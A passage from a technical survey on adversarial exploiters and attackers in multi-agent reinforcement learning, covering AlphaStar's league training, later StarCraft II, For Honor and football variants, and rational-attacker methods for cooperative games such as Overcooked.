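| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all saved players, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents that it can't beat | Current main agents, or earlier versions if it wins under 20% of games | All saved players |
| Saved | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating all saved players in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
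| Reset to the imitation network | Never | After every save | After a save, with a probability of 25% |

Two billion training steps took about half a day. Like the attackers in Go, a main exploiter can use a strategy that would lose to almost any other opponent. The version of AlphaStar that played against people was a main agent.

### How harder opponents get more games

When an agent plays saved opponents, the system picks opponent $B$ with probability

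$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}$$

where $x_B$ is the share of games the agent wins against $B$, and the sum runs over all available opponents. The usual weighting is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, and a larger $p$ concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. TiZero's training used this rule with $p = 2$.

Some opponents are too strong to learn from. Main exploiters, and main agents that are struggling, therefore use $f(x) = x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of about equal strength. With three opponents, the shares of games would be:

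| Opponent | Agent's win rate | Equal shares | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old main agent | 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| Recent main agent | 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| Exploiter | 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The weighting matters more in a large league. Suppose a main agent wins 95% of its games against 899 players but only 20% against one exploiter. Its average win rate is 94.9%, and learning to beat the exploiter would hardly raise it. If games were divided equally among opponents, the exploiter would get about 0.1% of them. Weighting by $(1-x)^2$ raises its share to 22%.

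### What the exploiters added

To measure the effect of the exploiters, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues on one map, with only Protoss players, for 10 billion steps. They rated the main agents by Elo and measured how well each league does against a rival league when both choose the best mixture of their players.

| League | Main agent's Elo | League's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
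| Main exploiters added | 1,693 | 35% |
| League exploiters added as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Both measures improved with each kind of exploiter, so this experiment shows no trade-off between average and worst-case strength. However, the opponents used for the Elo ratings included 20 league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training, so a main agent that had practised against exploiters may have had an advantage.

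A trade-off does appear in another experiment, which had no exploiters and varied only how the main agents' opponents were chosen:

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against an earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All earlier versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Earlier versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half harder earlier versions | 1,540 | 71% |

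Training only against the latest version produced a strong agent that could no longer beat some of its predecessors. Training only against earlier versions prevented this but made the agent weaker. Mixing the two gave the best result on both measures. However, the last column covers only opponents from the agent's own past, and a newly trained attacker might do much better against it.

### Why exploiters start again from human play

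An exploiter that trained without resets would tend to keep using a strategy that works. After a reset, it has to search for a strategy again, and by then the main agent may have learned to counter the previous exploit. Tseng and colleagues' iterated attackers in Go were not reset, and they kept returning to rings.

The imitation network is a good place to restart from because it can build every unit and plays differently from game to game. Without it, an agent might never learn some strategies. For example, an agent that already fights well with ground units will use flying units badly when it first tries a few, and lose more often, so it will stop building them long before it learns to use them well.

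Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of human data for main agents, but not separately for exploiters. Without human data, the agent reached an Elo of only 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" bot. Starting from the imitation network raised this to 1,020, adding a penalty for departing from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding rewards for following particular human strategies raised it to 1,540.

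The same penalty probably makes some exploits harder to find. A search that stays close to human play might never have found the ring attack on KataGo, for example.

During AlphaStar's training, the Protoss exploiters quickly tried many combinations of units, while the main agents' armies changed more slowly. This is evidence that the exploiters used varied strategies, but not necessarily that they found varied weaknesses in the main agents. An agent that never checks what its opponent is building could lose to several different armies for the same reason.

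### Exploiters that can't catch up

Each reset requires a lot of training, because the new exploiter has to catch up with a main agent that has been training since the start. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried AlphaStar's method in *TStarBot-X* with a system that generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. One full exploiter period took more than ten days, which left the league with too few players. Shorter periods produced exploiters too weak to challenge the main agent, and the gap widened as training continued. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days.

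Han and colleagues also had a weaker imitation network, which made each restart harder, so they let some exploiters continue from earlier ones. A predecessor is eligible if it wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the current main agent and no other exploiter has continued from it. A new exploiter starts as a copy of the eligible predecessor with the highest win rate. If no predecessor is eligible, it starts from the imitation network, which was trained on human play.

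This loses some of the variety that resets provide. To compensate, Han and colleagues trained six versions of the imitation network on games with particular units or strategies, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers, and assigned them to different exploiters. In week-long tests, these exploiters used more kinds of units and buildings than those in a scaled-down copy of AlphaStar's league, and the main agents became stronger. After 57 days of training, the final agents won 35 of 36 games against expert players, though no player had more than 13 games to look for a weakness.

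AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful over time. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues report the same decline after rebuilding AlphaStar and training it for ten days, but conclude that the exploiters were losing their ability to find weaknesses.

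They tested the rebuilt AlphaStar and their own agent, ROA-Star, against every player in both leagues:

| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against its worst opponent | 1% | 44% |

The rebuilt AlphaStar lost 99% of its games against at least one opponent while its own exploiters were succeeding less and less. This supports Huang and colleagues' explanation, at least for their copy. The original had far more computing power, so its exploiters may have remained effective for longer.

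### Directing the search

ROA-Star gives many exploiters a particular human strategy each. Some start as copies of the main agent and try to improve on a strategy with which it often wins. Others start from human play and follow a strategy that the main agent carries out badly. This spreads the search out, somewhat like the cells of a quality-diversity archive. However, ROA-Star also learns to predict what its opponent is building and gets a reward for scouting, so its better results don't come from the exploiters alone.

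*Minimax Exploiter* tries to make each exploiter cheaper to train. An ordinary exploiter learns only at the end of a game whether its strategy worked. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) add a reward during the game, based on how well the main agent thinks it is doing:

$$r' = r - \alpha \gamma \max_a Q(s', a)$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $Q(s', a)$ is the main agent's estimate of its future reward if it takes action $a$ there. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the extra reward. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a move that lowers the main agent's highest estimate from 4 to −4 earns the exploiter about 0.08 more than a move that leaves it at 4.

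Bairamian and colleagues tested the method in the sword-fighting game For Honor, without human data or league exploiters. In each of three 24-hour runs, 11 exploiters reached an 85% win rate against the current main agent. In a run of more than 100 hours, the method produced 16 such exploiters, compared with 13 for ordinary training. The best main agent trained with the new exploiters won 80% of its duels against the best one trained with ordinary exploiters.

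These figures count successful exploiters, not distinct exploits. The extra reward could steer the search away from the most serious weaknesses, because it favours positions that the main agent already rates as bad. KataGo's evaluation stays high until just before it loses a ring, so this reward would not encourage an attacker to build one.

In an experiment with Connect 4, an opponent's evaluations misled an exploiter that learned only from them. The opponent looked only three moves ahead, and the exploiter ended with an average score of about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. Another exploiter also learned from the results of its games and gave the evaluations a weight of only 0.01. It learned faster than an ordinary exploiter. The evaluations can therefore help, but their weight has to be small.

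Developers can also reward exploiters for a style of play. In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) suggest training an offensive exploiter to test the main agent's defence and a defensive one to test its attack. They don't report a separate test of this idea, but Bairamian and colleagues tried something similar in For Honor, rewarding some exploiters for landing hits and others for avoiding them. Main agents trained against the aggressive exploiters won 76% of their duels with main agents trained against ordinary exploiters, but those trained against the defensive exploiters won only 33%. Prescribing a style can therefore make exploiters less useful as training partners.

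Song and colleagues also left out league exploiters to save computation. Even so, each new main agent or exploiter took one to two days to reach an 80% win rate late in training.

Song and colleagues' earlier experiments show how a single weak opponent can reduce variety. When they included the simulator's built-in bot among the opponents, the policies learned to move the whole team forward, because the bot kept running offside. Rewarding defense did not change this, so they removed the bot.

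### Weaknesses that people found

AlphaStar's final version won 61 of its 90 games on the official StarCraft II server, which matched it with opponents by skill. It played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it and try again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

In the public recordings, Huang and colleagues found games in which top players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies. One was the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player secretly builds Photon Cannons, normally defensive buildings, near the opponent's base early in the game. AlphaStar rarely scouted, so it had little chance to notice the cannons in time.

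Vinyals and colleagues tested the league against 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies, including a cannon rush. The main agents beat a growing share of these agents during training. Either the main agents never learned to beat the cannon-rush agent, or it carried out the strategy less well than a top player does. Including a strategy in a test set doesn't necessarily mean testing a strong version of it.

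Han and colleagues noticed another possible weakness in the recordings. AlphaStar's Zerg agent used the same four unit types in all its games against other Zerg players. An opponent could prepare for that army in advance, although they did not test whether this works. The league's variety had apparently not carried over to the way this main agent played.

An agent can have a strange habit and still win most of its games. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* reports that a preliminary version of AlphaStar built so many Disruptors, a unit with an explosive attack, that it damaged its own army. It still won 10 of its 11 games against two professionals. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, the professional who won the other game, later told DeepMind that he could still spot some weaknesses in the improved version.

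Huang and colleagues gave people a better chance to find a reliable exploit by having three professionals play ROA-Star 20 times each and encouraging them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 12 games against one professional and 10 against each of the others. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat it consistently.

But ROA-Star's results got worse as the professionals learned more about it. It won at least three of its first five games against each of them, so it won at most seven of the last 15 against the two who tied with it over 20 games. The overall totals don't show how much the professionals improved, and 20 games may have been too few for them to perfect a strategy.

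### Using exploiters for diagnosis

A league produces many results that could help a tester. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player won at least 70% of its games against the next. They found about three million cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 that contained only main agents. Exploiters can form cycles with main agents or with each other, which gives them more chances to appear, but that can't explain such a large difference. Many exploiters evidently won through specialised strategies rather than general strength.

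The published analysis consists mostly of such cycles, ratings and unit counts. It doesn't cover which mistakes the exploiters took advantage of or how many of those mistakes were distinct. This isn't surprising, since an exploiter has served its purpose once the main agent learns to beat it, whether or not anyone understands why the exploiter won.

A tester could start with the exploiters that still beat the final main agent. AlphaStar's training already tracked which past exploiters were hard to beat, because main agents played extra games against them. Han and colleagues' final main agent won more than half its games against nearly every one of the 583 players in the league. Only a few recent exploiters still had the advantage, and recordings of their games would be the best place to look for remaining weaknesses.

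Such a list would still be incomplete, because the saved exploiters trained against earlier versions of the main agent. As with the defended versions of KataGo, newly trained attackers might still win. A fair test of league training would therefore freeze the final agent and train several new attackers against it, some starting from human play and some from random weights. It would also compare the computation they need with that needed to exploit an agent trained by ordinary self-play.

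If a copy of the main agent trained against only one exploiter and also started beating another, the two exploiters would probably be exploiting the same weakness in the main agent. The league's records can't show this, because a main agent trains against many opponents at once.

More recent projects, such as TiZero and Li, Ge and colleagues' 2026 capture-the-flag programs, have kept the weighted pool of opponents but have not always added exploiters. A pool without exploiters provides less practice against strategies that would never win in the main line of training, which may be why TiZero has trouble with a slow attacker. An exploiter with a different starting point might have found that weakness during training, although TiZero had no collection of human games to start from.

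## Attackers of cooperative teams

AlphaStar's exploiters, like the attackers in Go and poker, played against their targets. In a cooperative game, the target instead has a partner that earns the same reward. An attacker that replaces this partner and earns more when the team does badly can succeed by not helping. Any policy would fail with such a partner, so the team's failure is not evidence of a weakness in the target.

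Researchers have restricted the attacker in different ways. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, limited how many of a team's actions the attacker could change. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, required the attacker to behave in a way that would suit some partner.

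### Sabotage and misunderstanding in a corridor

Two robots meeting in a corridor, the earlier example of a cooperative game, show the difference between sabotage and a misunderstanding. The target can keep left or keep right, and its partner can do the same or block the way. Both robots earn 1 if they get past each other and 0 if they don't:

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right | Partner blocks |
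|---|---|---|---|
| Target keeps left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Target keeps right | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the target always keeps left, an attacker can hold the score at 0 by keeping right or by blocking, and it earns the same reward either way. Only keeping right exposes a limitation in the target, because a more flexible target could get past an attacker that keeps right, but no target could get past one that blocks.

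In a similar example by Lauffer and colleagues, sabotage costs the team a point, so the attacker always chooses it.

### A partner that would suit someone

Lauffer and colleagues call an attacker rational if its policy is a best response to at least one possible partner. The attack becomes

$$\min_{a} \; U(t, a) \quad \text{such that } a \in \text{BR}(p) \text{ for some partner } p$$

where $t$ is the target, $a$ is the attacker, $U$ is the shared reward, and $\text{BR}(p)$ is the set of best responses to $p$.

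In the corridor, keeping right is the best response to a robot that keeps right. Blocking earns 0 and is never a best response. Against a robot that keeps left with probability $q$, keeping left earns $q$ and keeping right earns $1 - q$, so at least one of them earns 0.5 or more.

The rule changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because the opponent that most reduces the target's return is already a best response to it. The attack on KataGo would be the same under the rule.

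A rational attack can still produce failures that are hard to avoid. In a single meeting in the corridor, the most a target can guarantee with every rational partner is 0.5, which it gets by choosing a side at random. A failure is more informative in a longer game, where the target has time to notice what its partner is doing and adapt.

### How the manipulator steers the attacker

Rational policy gradient enforces the rule with an additional learner, called the manipulator. The attacker trains with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game and tries to earn as much as possible there. Only the manipulator gets a reward for making the target fail, and it can influence the target only through what it teaches the attacker. Each update has four steps:

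1. Copy the attacker and train the copy briefly with the manipulator.
2. Let the trained copy play with the target.
3. Adjust the manipulator in the direction that would have made the team in step 2 score less. This requires calculating how the manipulator's behaviour affected the training in step 1.
4. Train the real attacker for one step with the adjusted manipulator.

In the corridor, suppose the attacker keeps right with probability $q$ and the manipulator with probability $m$, and neither blocks. They pass with probability $qm + (1-q)(1-m)$, which increases with $q$ at a rate of $2m - 1$. With a step size of 0.1, one step of training gives

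$$q' = q + 0.1\,(2m - 1)$$

The target always keeps left, so it gets past the attacker with probability $1 - q'$. When $q = 0.5$, a manipulator with $m = 0.6$ moves the attacker to $q' = 0.52$, and one with $m = 0.7$ moves it to $q' = 0.54$. The second manipulator is worse for the target, so step 3 increases $m$, and over many updates the attacker learns to keep right. The manipulator can't teach it to block, because blocking earns nothing with any manipulator.

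The attacker's training also gives a small weight to the score it earns with the target. Otherwise, the two might fail together only because the attacker had never trained with a partner that plays like the target. If this weight is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

The calculation in step 3 is noisy and needs large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that the attacker ends up a best response to at least one policy.

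### Attacks on finished policies

Two versions of the method attack a frozen target. The low-score attack (AP-RPG) minimises the target's score. The regret attack (PAIRED-A-RPG) also trains a third policy to cooperate with the attacker, and maximises the gap between that policy's score and the target's. Either attack becomes a training method if the target learns alongside the attacker.

Lauffer and colleagues tested both on a game in which two players collect red and green coins and score when they meet with matching colours. The researchers hid each player's position from the other so that the players couldn't react to each other's movements.

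| How the target trained | Score in training | Plain attack | Rational low-score attack | Rational regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Rational diversity training | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against a rational low-score attacker | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational regret attacker | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Diversity training, unrestricted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
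| Against an unrestricted low-score attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against an unrestricted regret attacker | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The plain attacker collects no coins, so every target scores 0 and the best looks the same as the worst. The rational attacks distinguish between targets, but not equally well. The low-score attack found almost no weakness in the self-play policy, while the regret attack cut that policy's score to 0.16. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the low-score attack finds weaknesses inconsistently.

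As with the learned attackers in poker, a good score against these attacks doesn't prove that a policy is robust. The target trained against a rational low-score attacker earned only 0.65 with its training partner, less than under either attack, so both attacks probably failed to find a partner that lowers its score further. The zeros in the fifth and sixth rows don't show that the rational attacks succeeded, because those targets had never learned to score.

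Lauffer and colleagues also attacked a self-play policy in Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each dish. In a small kitchen called Cramped Room, the policy scores 240 with a copy of itself. With the plain attacker, which stands in front of the plate dispenser, it scores 0. With the rational low-score attacker it scores 4.6, or about one dish every four games. (The project page by Lauffer and colleagues gives 0 for this attack too.)

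The target had learned to rely on both cooks moving around each other clockwise. The rational attacker moves counterclockwise, and each cook waits for the other to get out of the way. The two attacks have almost the same score, but only the rational one exposes a weakness that developers can fix, for instance by training the policy with partners that move in either direction.

### Policies that differ without sabotage

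Adversarial diversity, an earlier method, trains a group of policies to score well with copies of themselves (self-play) and badly with each other (cross-play). This also rewards sabotage. In Cramped Room, two policies trained this way scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play. The cross-play score was low because they blocked the plate dispenser, not because they had learned incompatible ways to cook. CoMeDi was designed to prevent such sabotage, but its policies scored 220 and 2, with the same blocking.

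With the rationality rule added, the policies scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows very little genuine diversity. That is hard to reconcile with their own attack, which found a rational partner in the same kitchen with which a self-play policy almost never delivers a dish. One possible explanation is that the policies had learned to adapt to each other, because their training gave some weight to cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues report that reducing this weight makes policies more different but tends to make them less robust. A tester who wants a list of possible misunderstandings would need a smaller weight.

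In the coin game, with positions visible again, rational diversity training did produce two different policies, each favouring a different colour. When paired, they first collect different colours, then adapt to the mismatch, so they still earn part of the reward. CoMeDi's policies earn nothing together in this game.

### Sabotage that the rule still permits

The definition of a rational attacker does not always exclude one that just blocks. If both robots in the corridor could block, blocking would be a best response to a manipulator that blocks, because every other choice would also earn 0. The gradient method is unlikely to produce such an attacker, since a manipulator that blocks gives the attacker no reward to learn from.

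*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a more practical problem, in which a robot cook works well but stops for the rest of the game if its partner comes too close. The cook can be a best response to a partner who keeps their distance, because it never stops with that partner. With anyone else it may ruin the game, and the partner can do nothing afterwards to fix it.

*ROTATE* is a training method that repeatedly generates new partners for an agent. It rewards a partner for the agent's regret, plus $\lambda$ times the highest score that anyone could earn with that partner. If $R$ is that highest score, the reward guarantees that the best partner by this measure satisfies

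$$R \ge \frac{\lambda R_{\max} + R_{\min}}{\lambda + 1}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the best score any team can achieve, and $R_{\min}$ is the agent's score with its worst possible partner. If these are 240 and 0, a $\lambda$ of 1 guarantees a score of at least 120, and a $\lambda$ of 3 guarantees 180.

This version covers only games from the normal start, so it would still allow the robot cook that stops. *ROTATE* therefore applies the same idea to situations that arise during play, including those the agent reaches with the partner. The guarantee is an average over these situations, so sabotage in a few rare ones is still possible.

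Wang, Rahman and colleagues tested this in a five-round game that either player can end for a one-point penalty. A partner trained to maximise regret from the start of the game was almost certain to end it in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, while *ROTATE*'s partner almost never ended it in any of them.

However, *ROTATE* can permit behaviour that the rationality rule forbids. In one of Lauffer and colleagues' examples, a partner can accept a score of 0.9 instead of 1 with a well-matched teammate in order to make a mismatched one score −1 instead of 0. This is never a best response, because the partner earns less with either teammate. But it raises the mismatched teammate's regret from 1 to 1.9, and the partner still looks competent.

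Sabotage seems to matter less when training policies than when diagnosing their weaknesses. *JaxAHT* (2026), a benchmark of methods for cooperating with unfamiliar partners, found that no method was best on every task. CoMeDi was among the three strongest overall, even though its policies had sabotaged each other in Lauffer and colleagues' tests. The other two were *ROTATE* and a simpler method.

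### Overriding a few actions in StarCraft II

Yuan and colleagues' method, ROMANCE, attacks teams of StarCraft II units in small battles against the game's built-in AI. The attacker overrides the team's actions up to a fixed number of times per battle, between four and eight in the main tests, rather than replacing a team member. It learns only which unit to override and when. The unit then takes the action with the lowest estimated value according to its own network, so the attack needs access to those estimates.

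ROMANCE keeps an archive of attackers and compares them by their choices. In each situation, an attacker has a probability of overriding each unit, and a probability of doing nothing. For two attackers with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, the distance is

$$D(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

averaged over the situations in which either one attacks. It is 0 if the attackers always choose alike. If one always overrides the healer where the other always overrides a soldier, it is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the maximum.

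A new attacker joins the archive if it differs enough from the most similar one already there. Otherwise, ROMANCE keeps one of the two at random, and when the archive is full, it deletes the oldest attacker. MAP-Elites would keep the stronger of two similar attackers. ROMANCE can therefore lose its strongest attacker or the only one of its kind, which may be acceptable for training a team but is a drawback for compiling a list of weaknesses.

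The distance also describes the attackers' behavior rather than the team's mistakes. Two attackers that override different units may exploit the same weakness, such as the rest of the team never waiting for a missing member. A related method for attacks on messages between teammates compares attackers by how the attacked team behaves, according to the research news service AlphaGalileo (2024). This comparison is closer to what a tester needs.

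On a map with five units per side, teams with different training had the following win rates. All the defended teams trained with up to eight overrides per battle:

| Training | No attack | Random attack | Learned attackers, 8 overrides | Learned attackers, 14 overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 78.8% | 26.7% | 2.8% |
| Against one attacker | 96.4% | 84.3% | 56.1% | 18.6% |
| Against several attackers, no reward for variety | 98.1% | 87.3% | 64.1% | 14.0% |
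| ROMANCE | 97.9% | 89.1% | 81.6% | 41.5% |

On all six maps, the learned attackers reduced the ordinary team's win rate from around 90% or more to between 21% and 43%. ROMANCE's advantage over the other defences is less certain, because the learned attackers came from other runs of ROMANCE. Under random attacks, ROMANCE's results on five of the six maps were not significantly different from those of training against several attackers without a reward for variety.

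Yuan and colleagues describe one of the mistakes. When the attacker draws a Marauder, a heavily armoured soldier, away from the group, the ordinary team keeps attacking without it and takes heavy losses. The ROMANCE team retreats until the Marauder returns. Yuan and colleagues don't list the ordinary team's other mistakes or count how many different ones the archive exposed.

More recent work has mainly looked for stronger attacks of this type. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most earlier attacks target one agent at a time, which lets its teammates adapt by helping. Its attack therefore also targets the agents that help. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method with teams trained by ROMANCE and teams trained against Wolfpack, and also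 includes attacks that distort what an agent observes.

### When a failure is informative

In football, Samvelyan and colleagues count a bad result against the target only if a reference policy does better from the same position. The same test would work in a cooperative game, with a reference policy replacing the target beside the same partner. It would rule out the partner that blocks the corridor, because no reference policy gets past it. But it would accept a partner that blocks every robot except those that flash their lights twice. A reference policy that gives this signal would get past, although the target's only fault is not having learned an arbitrary signal.

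A reference policy also has to be good enough to estimate regret accurately. *JaxAHT* trained a separate policy for most of its test partners to estimate the best possible score with each one. Agents trained with many different partners sometimes scored higher than these policies, so regret based on those estimates would have been too low.

The rationality rule works best for a policy that will meet competent strangers, because it limits the search to habits that a well-meaning partner might have. It is less useful for broken partners, because the behavior of a robot with a faulty sensor may not be a best response to anyone. If the manipulator scores well with the attacker, then cooperation with that attacker was possible, which is some of the evidence that a reference policy provides in football. Lauffer and colleagues discard the manipulators after training, but a tester could keep them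 and report their scores.

Limiting the number of overrides suits such faults better, but it doesn't show that the team could have avoided losing, because overriding one unit at the wrong moment might lose the battle for any team. Retraining gives better evidence. On the five-unit map, the ordinary team lost about 73% of its battles against the learned attackers, and the ROMANCE team lost about 18%. Roughly three quarters of the ordinary team's losses were therefore avoidable. The rest may have been unavoidable or may reflect weaknesses that ROMANCE did not fix.

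None of these restrictions shows whether two informative failures have the same cause. Training with one rational attacker and then playing another would test this, as suggested for AlphaStar's exploiters. *JaxAHT* similarly pairs every test partner with the policies trained for all the others. It finds that most partners need their own response, with some overlap among partners trained in the same way.
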